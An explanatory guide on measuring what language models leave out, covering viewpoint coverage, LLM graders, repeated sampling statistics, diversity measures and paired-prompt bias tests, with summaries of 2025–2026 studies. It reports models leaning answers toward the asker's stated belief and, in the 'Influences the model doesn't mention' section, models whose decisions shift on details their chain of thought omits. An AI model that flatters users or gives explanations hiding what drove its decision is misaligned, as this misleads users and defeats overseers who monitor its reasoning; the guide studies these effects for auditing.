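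A hand-made check can record the difference by giving each view two marks, one if the answer mentions the view and another if it states the view as supporters would, with their main reason. In the example, the answer might score 0.5 on the first mark and only 0.25 on the second. Someone who holds the view can best judge the second mark. If no such person is available, the compiler can compare the answer's wording with the organization's own publication.

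### Lists drawn from what people write

Recruiting a thousand people for every question isn't practical, so some researchers take their reference views from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a test built from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Software splits each comment into separate opinions, groups those that make the same point and summarizes each group. An LLM grader then identifies which of these opinions a model's output expresses, and the test reports the equivalents of coverage and validity.

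The main finding is that coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. Models also got worse at judging what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick the more popular of two opinions about a personal conflict. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why this is easy to miss. A model's answers, taken together, may match the range of public opinion even though each one leans towards the person who asked. Someone who wants to see the full range is therefore better off leaving their own view out of the question.

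Several of PluralEval's limits appear in its public peer reviews. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so the list over-represents men's views. One reviewer noted that the test counts the views found across several answers to the same prompt, although a user normally reads only one. Another asked whether the LLM grader's matches were reliable. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the grader's decisions, half of them matches, and the people agreed with 80%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Most of the errors made coverage look higher than it is, because the grader accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but made a different point.

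The same reviewer wanted evidence that people would also see high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this is hard to test, because the raters would first have to know all the viewpoints. Human raters therefore need a reference list, just as software does.

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models' outputs with individual human responses instead of with viewpoints. They used three creative tasks: thinking of unusual uses for an object, naming words that are as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Software turned every response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A human response counts as covered if any model output lies within a set distance of it. If people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, make a swing or hold up trousers, and a model suggests only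 the first two, the model covers two of the three responses.

Five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters covered 35% to 47% of the human responses on average, depending on the task. An equally large sample of other people's responses covered about 89%, which is a more realistic benchmark than 100%. A model that scores below 100% isn't necessarily narrower than a group of people.

Between 94% and 98% of the models' outputs were close to something a person had written, compared with 90% to 93% for the second human sample. The models therefore had high validity, but their coverage was low. The writing they missed was mostly unusual. In the fan fiction, they more often matched passages with the original characters and settings, and more often missed fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Making the models' output more random raised coverage but also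 produced more responses unlike anything people had written. These are small models doing creative work, so the percentages don't carry over to arguments about public policy. The results do suggest that a compiler should look hardest for the views furthest from the usual ones.

### Who compiles the list

A reference list of viewpoints reflects the defaults of whoever compiled it. Everyone who voted in OvertonBench lives in the United States, so its Overton windows are American. Wu and Bodhwani looked for studies of Overton pluralism up to October 2026 and found four that met their criteria, including OvertonBench. None of the four measured coverage separately for different countries, regions or groups within a population.

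They recommend asking who proposed the views, who judged them relevant, and what happened when those judges disagreed. They also point out that people cannot choose a view they haven't been shown. This problem affects even lists that come from the public. The first participants in OvertonBench had few statements by others to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the 45 questions about values, a language model wrote these statements, using real participants' answers to other questions as examples. Later participants also voted on statements by real people, which reduces the problem. Fu and colleagues took their reference views from a dataset that a model wrote and people then reviewed. Reviewers can remove a bad view but are less likely to notice a missing one.

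As with the claims in a summary, the score also depends on how finely the compiler divides the views. If the list about rents had separate entries for small landlords who can't afford repairs and large landlords who would sell their properties, it would have nine entries instead of eight. An answer that covered the small landlords, but not the large ones, and three of the other views would then score 4/9 instead of 4/8.

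Two people who disagree about the issue can each list the viewpoints on it without seeing the other's list. Comparing the lists shows which views each person overlooked. If they cannot agree on whether a view is reasonable, they can calculate coverage with and without it.

### When the grader has the same blind spot

Having a model do the whole job is risky because a model that rarely gives a view in its answers may also omit it from the reference list. Suppose an LLM grader compiled the list about rents and included only the first five entries. The answer would match four of them, so coverage would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. Evictions, public housing and negotiated rents would be missing from both the answer and the list, and no one could tell this from the score.

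Models that grade answers have trouble even when people supply the viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models understand texts with several opinions, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. For example, a grader might count "although a cap helps some tenants" as an argument for a rent cap in a text that goes on to reject it.

OvertonBench's automated version shows how large the errors can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted each person's rating from their written statement and their ratings of other models' answers, and was off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's ratings of the other seven answers would have been off by 0.70, so Gemini added little. Poole-Dayan and colleagues still report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from people and from Gemini. That figure is an average over eight rankings, each of which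 used Gemini's predictions for one model and people's ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by Gemini's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first for coverage of the political questions by Gemini's scores but seventh by people's ratings.

The only OvertonBench scores for GPT-5.1 (0.33), Grok 4 (0.35) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.19) come from this grader, so they are weak evidence about those models. All three models are also no longer current.

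As with long summaries, it is safer for people to compile the list of viewpoints and for a model only to find the matching sentences. People can then check those sentences, starting with the least familiar views. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does offer a case for using graders. It identifies conditions under which models predict a group's overall opinion better than human annotators do, including annotators from that group, and says these conditions are common in practice. This is plausible, since one member of a group can be a poor guide to its average. But predicting how a group will answer a given question is different from noticing that an answer has left out the group's main concern.

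### Asking the model what it left out

Asking a model what its first answer left out is worth the minute it takes, because the model can often name missing arguments. But its reply is weak evidence of how good the answer was. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which models that reflected on their own judgements tended to reinforce them, so a model's assurance that nothing important is missing means little. A list of omissions doesn't show that the answer was poor either, because a model will usually produce one when asked.

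A leading question such as "Didn't you ignore landlords?" invites the model to agree. It is better to paste the answer into a fresh session, without saying who wrote it or what seems to be missing, and ask which people would feel it leaves out their view and what they would add.

A second model may notice things the first missed, but models share many gaps. Even together, eight models' answers left about 31% of OvertonBench's viewpoints uncovered. When Joshi and colleagues replaced two of their three agents with different models, the system's accuracy hardly changed.

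Each suggestion is a lead to check. If a suggestion is that the answer about rents ignored disabled tenants, the next step is to find what a disabled people's organization has written about rent caps. The organization may support a cap, oppose one or care more about step-free housing, and the suggestion may be wrong. If the view is real and relevant, it belongs on the list. The original coverage score should stay on record beside the new one, because a list that includes the model's suggestions is no longer independent of the model.

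## Repeating a prompt to measure the default answer

Finding out whether a model usually leaves something out requires sampling the same prompt repeatedly, because checking one answer against a reference list can only show what that answer leaves out.

Suppose someone sends a chatbot the prompt "Write about a famous physicist" 20 times. It writes about Albert Einstein 14 times, Marie Curie three times, Isaac Newton twice and Richard Feynman once. All the calculations below use these invented results.

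### Setting up the runs

1. Fix the prompt and paste it in unchanged every time.
2. Start a new session for each run, with memory and custom instructions off. In a continuing chat the model can see its earlier answers, so it may avoid or repeat them.
3. Write down the categories before looking at any answers. Decide where to put an essay about both Marie and Pierre Curie, a refusal, or a reply that asks which century the user has in mind. People who decide afterwards tend to sort doubtful cases the way they expected.
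4. Choose the number of runs in advance, or a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on who is winning. Someone who stops as soon as Einstein reaches 75% will exaggerate his share.
5. Count the answers, and note the product, the model, the date and whether web search was on.

If web search is on, it helps to save the sources too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources even when the answers were worded similarly.

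Sorting by hand is easy when the category is a name. An LLM grader can handle larger jobs, but people should label a sample themselves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that statistical tests on a grader's raw scores can produce false findings even when the grader agrees closely with people.

### The margin of error

Einstein's share is 14/20, or 70%, but another 20 runs might give 12 or 16. The Wilson interval turns the count into a range of plausible true rates. For an observed share p in n runs, it is

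(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this comes to (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. If many people each did 20 runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate.

Curie's interval is 5% to 36%, so the model clearly writes about Einstein more often than about her. The data don't quite show that it writes about him more than half the time, because his interval starts just below 50%.

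A more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 50% to 90% here, but it is unreliable when the proportion is close to 0% or 100%. If all 20 answers had been about Einstein, it would give a range from 100% to 100%, but 20 runs can't prove that the model never writes about anyone else. The Wilson interval would be 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested both methods on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 data points, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's came close to 95% even in small samples. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(14, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the Wilson interval.

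### Answers that never appeared

None of the 20 answers was about Lise Meitner, who helped explain nuclear fission, but the model may still write about her sometimes. If it does so at a rate p, the chance that she is missing from all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 runs without Meitner, her true rate could be as high as about 15%. A model that wrote about her in one answer out of ten would have a 12% chance of leaving her out of all 20.

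The limit falls to 3% after 100 runs without her, and to 1% after 300. The rule applies to only one name at a time. Dozens of absent physicists can't all have a rate of 15%, so the sample-coverage estimate described below covers them as a group.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on how narrow the interval needs to be. To estimate a share p to within h either way takes about

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h²

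runs. For a share near 70%, that is about 80 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and about 320 for five. Twenty runs are enough to reveal a strong default but not to tell a rate of 60% from one of 75%.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends repeating a prompt until the interval is narrow enough for the decision. It mentions seven or eight runs as a possible starting point but warns that this figure comes from a small set of Swiss queries. Arawjo's software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items.

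When the aim is to compare several prompts, a short pilot can set the number. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, uses a measure of reliability,

G = c / (c + r/n),

where c is the variance between prompts and r is the variance between runs of the same prompt. Reaching a G of 0.8 takes n = 4r/c runs. For 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough, because the questions produced very different answers. For five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, even five runs gave a G of only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52.

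An earlier version of Żatuchin's paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after discovering that the analysis had used synthetic data in place of the real data. All the data come from brand recommendations, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, but the argument for a pilot doesn't depend on either fact.

Some models' answers vary more between runs than others'. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models read the profiles of survey respondents and predicted each person's answers to two questions ten times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

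Extra runs only average out the randomness in how a model picks its words. They don't show how the answer would change with different wording or a month later. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit in which the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. Even with the temperature set to zero, 9% to 28% of decisions in that audit changed between runs. Twenty runs spread over several days and two or three wordings are a better guide to what users will see than 20 runs in one afternoon.

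### The effective number of answers

The invented model named four physicists, but four overstates its variety, since most of the answers were about one man. Hill–Shannon diversity corrects for this. It is the exponential of the entropy,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers about physicist i.

| Physicist | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
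| Curie | 3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Newton | 2 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Feynman | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The exponential of 0.91 is about 2.5, so the answers are as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among 2.5 people. The score would be 1 if all 20 answers were about Einstein, and 4 if five were about each of the four physicists. Researchers prefer this score to entropy because a score of 5 means twice as much variety as a score of 2.5.

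### Making samples comparable

The 20 runs may have missed some of the model's rarer choices. Sample coverage estimates how much they caught. It is the share of all the answers the model would ever give that are about people who have already turned up. (It has nothing to do with coverage of a reference list. Four names are only 0.4% of the 1,077 physicists that Wikipedia lists.) The estimator relies on the names that appeared only once or twice, because a sample with many one-off names probably has more still to find:

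C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂).

Here f₁ is the number of names that appeared once (only Feynman) and f₂ is the number that appeared twice (only Newton). The result is 1 − (1/20) × (19/21), or about 0.95, so the next answer has roughly a 5% chance of being about someone new.

Suppose a second model, also run 20 times, writes about Einstein six times, Curie four times, Newton and Feynman twice each, and six other people once each. Its Hill–Shannon diversity is 7.7, about three times the first model's. Its sample coverage is 0.71, so answers that didn't appear in the 20 runs make up nearly a third of what it would say, compared with a twentieth for the first model. The true gap in diversity is probably wider than the scores suggest, because the same number of runs captures more of the less varied model's answers.

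Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species in two forests, and they solve it by cutting the samples down to equal coverage. Here that would leave only two or three of the first model's runs, so it would be better to keep running the second model until its coverage also reaches 0.95.

### Trees, physicists and proofs

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is the largest recent count of this kind. Between July and October 2026, Parikh tested 105 models, up to GPT-6.1, on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models received each prompt eight times, with no system prompt. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

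Oak was just as dominant without the one-word limit, so the limit doesn't explain these results. It did affect the answers about painters, where Picasso led the one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh led the longer ones. Models also don't simply pick the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it made up only four of the 828 vegetable answers.

Eight runs of one prompt on one model provide little information about its answers, because by the rule of three, an answer that never appeared could still come up about a third of the time. Eight runs can still reveal a strong default, which isn't always the popular answer. Claude Fable 5 named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese, and mango all eight times it was asked for a fruit.

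Kirsten and colleagues tested longer answers from ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and several older ones. They asked the models to name or quote a well-known physicist, or to write a poem, story, article or short biography about one, and repeated each request 100 times. Together, the models named 70 physicists, 6% of those on Wikipedia's list. All 100 of Llama 4 Scout's short articles were about Stephen Hawking.

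The percentage of listed people that the models named depends heavily on the length of the list. The models named 121 composers and 70 physicists, but the composers were only 2% of the 4,983 on Wikipedia's list. The 77 women philosophers they named were 24% of a list of 316. Few of the 1,077 listed physicists are famous, so nobody should expect a percentage close to 100%. The number of different names and each name's share are easier to interpret.

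The finding that the models always used Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes rests on only ten attempts per model. By the rule of three, a model that used Euclid's proof in all ten attempts could still use another proof up to about 30% of the time. The result is more convincing because several models did the same. On another theorem, the models split by developer, with the Gemini models arguing by induction and the GPT models using a theorem of Euler's. A student who always asks the same chatbot may therefore never see the other approach.

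### Asking for alternatives

A model that always names Einstein may know hundreds of other physicists. Kirsten and colleagues tried three ways of drawing them out, using six professions:

- They asked "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in the same chat.
- They started a new chat each time and listed the people to avoid.
- They added "Generate 10 different responses" to the original prompt.

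Ten ordinary runs produced an average of 2.9 different valid names. Asking again in the same chat produced 8.2, and listing people to avoid produced 7.8. Asking for ten at once produced fewer names per model than either method, but more than ordinary runs for every model. Raising the temperature had little effect. Gemini 3 Flash opened a piece about a chemist differently but still wrote about Antoine Lavoisier.

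A model can sometimes give many more answers than it gives by default. When asked 100 times to name a well-known physicist, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same name every time. When the prompt listed everyone it had already named, it produced 97 different names. Smaller models ran out sooner and started to make mistakes. After 100 rounds, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid because the people didn't exist or weren't known for the profession.

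Someone who wants variety should therefore ask for it and check any unfamiliar names. But most users won't ask, so a default measured with ordinary runs describes what they get.

### Favourite brands and places

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChoiceEval, a test built from the kind of questions people ask chatbots, such as which phone to buy. For each of ten topics, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each of nine kinds of consumer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment, making 207 questions per topic. The researchers asked each question in a fresh session and recorded the first five recommendations. ChoiceEval thus tests whether a default persists when the wording and the apparent user change.

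It usually did. The table shows how often each model's favourite appeared among its five recommendations in March 2025.

| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla, 91% | Tesla, 92% | Tesla, 89% |
| Smartphones | Samsung, 91% | Samsung, 97% | Samsung, 100% |
| Telecom services | Verizon, 88% | T-Mobile, 93% | Verizon, 86% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 64% | Marriott, 77% | Marriott, 43% |
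| Universities | Stanford, 85% | Stanford, 64% | Stanford, 48% |
| Wine countries | France, 90% | US, 86% | France, 100% |

Several brands can each appear in most answers when every answer has five places, so 92% for Tesla doesn't mean that the model left out its rivals. A high rate may also be reasonable, since a list of five recommended smartphones would be odd without Samsung.

Rienecker and colleagues measured the American tilt as the logarithm of the ratio between American and other recommendations, adding 0.5 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. For GPT-4o's hotel recommendations, the average log ratio of American to Asian chains was 2.41, so American chains appeared about 11 times as often (e^2.41 ≈ 11). DeepSeek-V3 leaned less towards the United States overall, and for weekend breaks it recommended European cities more often than American ones.

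Rienecker and colleagues then compared the recommendations with outside data. Only four of the ten best-selling running-shoe brands and four of the top ten universities in the QS ranking are American, but the models recommended mostly American ones in both cases. Their comparison for weekend breaks is weaker. GPT-4o's top ten recommendations were nine American cities and Barcelona, and they compared these with the cities that receive the most international visitors, eight of which are in Asia. Few people fly to another continent for a weekend, so the right answer depends on where the user lives. The questions were in English and didn't include the user's location. The researchers were working in Sweden, where a recommendation of Verizon isn't useful.

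All three models are now out of date, but newer models also have strong brand defaults. In Parikh's census, Toyota made up 94% of the car brands, so the favourite isn't always American. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products that were identical except for the brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, although an even-handed choice would have picked it about 67 times. Some preference for a known name is sensible, since a reputation is evidence of quality, but a preference this strong leaves a new company with no chance unless its product is visibly better.

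### Is knowledge narrowing?

If millions of people receive the same few answers, they may come to know less as a group. Andrew Peterson describes an economic version of this worry, "knowledge collapse", in which access to human knowledge is "increasingly mediated by a partial and increasingly narrow subset of views".

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether the range of claims models make is narrowing. They studied 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics such as democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They used 200 prompts per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy", and collected 1.7 million responses. Software split these into 70 million claims and grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then cut the samples to equal coverage and calculated the Hill–Shannon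 diversity of the claims.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most varied model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics contained 3,110. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results had lower sample coverage than the models' responses.

Larger models produced less diverse output than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also score as more diverse because they make more mistakes, and the method counts false claims as well as true ones.

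Giving models retrieved web pages added about 660 effective claims to an average of 940. Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than those from the other countries. The pages came from a search in the US region, and countries with more varied search results gained more. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia, and no country showed the reverse.

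Other studies find less variety in newer models, but they count different things:

| Study | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Claims in texts about a topic | More variety, except in Qwen |
| *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) | Grammar and vocabulary in news writing | Less variety |
| Parikh | One-word choices | GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to other models' answers; the newest Claude models moved away |
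| Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | 25 features of content, wording and layout | Each model repeats itself more, but models differ more from one another |

Kirsten and colleagues' figures also suggest narrower choices. In ten ordinary runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an average of 3.5 names and Gemini 3 Flash only 1.9.

These findings are compatible, because a newer model's answers may all be about Einstein and yet contain more varied information about him. The results also depend on the measure. Many earlier claims that models are all alike rest on embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent a text's meaning. Wright and colleagues point out that embeddings give "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1. When they measured their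 own data with embeddings, most of the improvement over time disappeared.

Models' first choices seem to be narrowing in several families, but the evidence therefore doesn't support a steady narrowing of everything models say. It also doesn't rule out knowledge collapse, which depends on what people read as well as on what models write. Every model Wright and colleagues tested offered less variety than the web pages behind the top 40 Google results, so people who switch from such pages to a chatbot could see a narrower range of claims even while chatbots improve.

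## Changing one detail of a prompt to find a hidden influence

Paired prompts can show which part of a prompt influences a model's answer, whereas repeated sampling only shows what the model usually says. The tester writes two requests that are identical except for one detail, sends both and compares the answers. Rickman did this with care records, switching the gender. Auditors also swap the political side in questions about politics and the kind of person in image prompts.

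Suppose a letting agent uses a chatbot to choose which applicants to invite to a flat viewing, and wants to know whether it treats "Mr" and "Ms" alike.

1. Choose a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. An applicant's title shouldn't, but their income may.
2. Collect many real cases, including borderline ones. The chatbot will probably accept a perfect application and reject a hopeless one whatever the title.
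3. Make two versions of each case, changing only the chosen detail and anything that has to agree with it, such as pronouns.
4. Send each version in a new session, with the same question and settings.
5. Count the pairs in which the decision flips, and keep the two directions separate.

### Counting the flips

Here is an invented result for 200 applications:

| | "Mr" version accepted | "Mr" version rejected |
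|---|---|---|
| "Ms" version accepted | 110 | 24 |
| "Ms" version rejected | 10 | 56 |

The chatbot accepted 134 of the "Ms" versions (67%) and 120 of the "Mr" versions (60%), an effect of seven percentage points. Counting only the pairs where the decision flipped gives the same figure, since (24 − 10)/200 = 0.07.

The total number of flips is hard to interpret, because even two copies of the same prompt will sometimes get different decisions. But chance flips should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

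χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 34 ≈ 5.8,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. In other words, if the title made no difference, a split this uneven would turn up in about one experiment in 50. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(24, 34).pvalue` gives an exact version, 0.024. The 95% interval for the effect is wide, at roughly 1 to 13 points.

Pairing the answers makes the test much more sensitive. Comparing 67% of 200 with 60% of 200 as if the two sets of answers were unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.15.

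McNemar's test can miss an influence that works in opposite directions for different applications. If the chatbot favoured women for family houses and men for studio flats, the flips might balance. To check for this, the agent could send some applications twice, unchanged. If 5% of those pairs flipped and 17% of the "Mr" and "Ms" pairs did, the title would matter even if the flips were evenly split between favouring men and favouring women.

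### Testing many details

Suppose the agent tested ten details, such as the title and applicants' hobbies and home towns. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten independent tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the result for the title no longer passes. With 34 flips, the split would have to be at least 26 to 8. The title may still matter, but the agent needs more evidence. It could test the title alone on new applications, which requires no correction, or use more applications from the start. With 400 applications and flips at the same rate (48 and 20), the p-value would be about 0.001.

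The correction works only if people count every detail they tried, including the ones that showed nothing.

### Influences the model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure, including the choice of which details to change. They looked for details that change a model's decisions but that it rarely mentions in its reasoning. The models wrote out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each decision. Developers sometimes monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble.

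The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 applications), approve loans (2,500) and admit university applicants (1,500). The loan and university applications were synthetic. For each model and task, the procedure went as follows:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each.
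2. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests details that might affect a decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. For each detail, it writes instructions for adding the detail to an application and for removing it. An LLM grader rejects details whose two versions differ in other ways as well.
4. The tested model judges the original applications. If it cites a detail as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the software drops that detail, because its influence isn't hidden.
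5. The tested model judges pairs of applications, starting with 20 from each group and doubling the number each round. After each round, the software drops any detail that the model cited in more than 30% of the flipped cases.
6. A detail counts as a hidden influence if it passes McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction.

The software also cuts costs by about a third by abandoning details that have almost no chance of passing and stopping early when the evidence is overwhelming.

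Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications were identical except for a single sentence about religion. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either financial explanation would seem sensible to someone who read only that response.

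| Task | Hidden influence in favour of | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | People with good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
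| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| University | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The hiring task covered only one job, in software engineering, so the direction might differ for nurses or chief executives. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in the neutral sense and leave it to others to decide which influences are unfair. A bank, for example, might defend a preference for clear English, though it would probably want to know about it.

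The method worked fairly well in tests on known biases. When Gemma 3 27B was instructed to favour or penalize certain details without saying so, the software found 85% of these planted biases, always in the right direction. In five repeats of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found an effect of gender every time and of good English four times. However, a third of the reported effects have 95% intervals that include zero, which shouldn't happen to effects that passed such a strict test. The most likely explanation is that the intervals ignore the pairing.

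Grok 4.1 Fast showed no hidden influences in the university task, mainly because it mentioned nearly everything. The software dropped 87% of the suggested details at the start because Grok cited them so often. Grok mentioned one detail related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A model can therefore pass while still being influenced by a detail, as long as it mentions that detail often enough. Grok also sometimes mentioned a detail only to dismiss it, as in "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the software counted that as citing it.

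A model's stated reasons therefore don't include everything that influenced its answer. A user can test whether religion affected a decision by changing the religion in the prompt and asking again, but can't settle the question by reading the explanation. Longer reasoning may not reveal these influences either. QwQ-32B, which its developer trained to reason at length, had at least as many hidden influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

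The search tests only details that a language model suggested, so it can miss others that matter. People who know the field can add their own.

### The same policy, old or new

Paired prompts can vary the situation instead of the person. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović presented policies to chatbots either as new proposals or as already in force. The chatbots backed existing policies about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

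ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios, which combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three kinds of user and two phrasings. For each scenario, the researchers set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and wrote an old-policy and a new-policy version of each, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot. An LLM grader sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample.

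In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against it. When the staffer instead asks whether to repeal an existing pause policy, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

ScholarPeer also reports the effect as an odds ratio of 7.5, which sounds larger than "twice as often". The two percentages alone give (0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) ≈ 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the effect.

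Whether a policy already exists is more relevant than an applicant's title. Repeal has drawbacks, and people may have adapted to the policy, so a careful adviser might also lean towards keeping it. The experiment shows that this detail has a large effect, but not how large the effect should be. For someone who wants advice, the simplest precaution is to ask about the policy twice, once as an existing policy and once as a new proposal. Wynes suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for something new.

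### When a swap changes too much

Changing one detail often changes others. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, the LLM grader rejected 42% of the suggested details because adding or removing them altered something else. But it missed some problems, such as in the religion example, where the applicant was called Miguel Garcia and had a Hindu affiliation. This rare combination might have affected the decision by itself. The preference for Spanish speakers in hiring is also hard to interpret, because a follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B was responding to ethnicity or culture as well as to the ability to speak another language.

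Testers can reduce this problem by signalling the same attribute in several ways. Arcuschin and colleagues' software changed "he" to "she" in some versions and "Neil" to "Neila" in others, and sometimes added an explicit label such as "male Director". The significant results all pointed in the same direction, which would be surprising if they came from a quirk of one name or phrase.

Explicit labels can distort a test because people seldom write that way. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) studied templates, which are sentences with a blank for the group, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They filled the blanks with six groups and had models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The models included small versions of Llama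 3 and Qwen 2.5 and some much older ones.

For each group, they compared the rate at which a model wrongly labelled sentences as negative with the average across groups:

gap = error rate for the group − mean error rate of all groups.

Across three sets of templates, the models tended to make this mistake unusually often when the sentence said "White". Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is markedness rather than prejudice against White people. Writers seldom mention that a president is White, so a model trained mostly on web text may be responding to the oddness of the phrase "White president". They haven't proved this explanation, but the result is a good reason to distrust a comparison of "a Black applicant" with "a White applicant".

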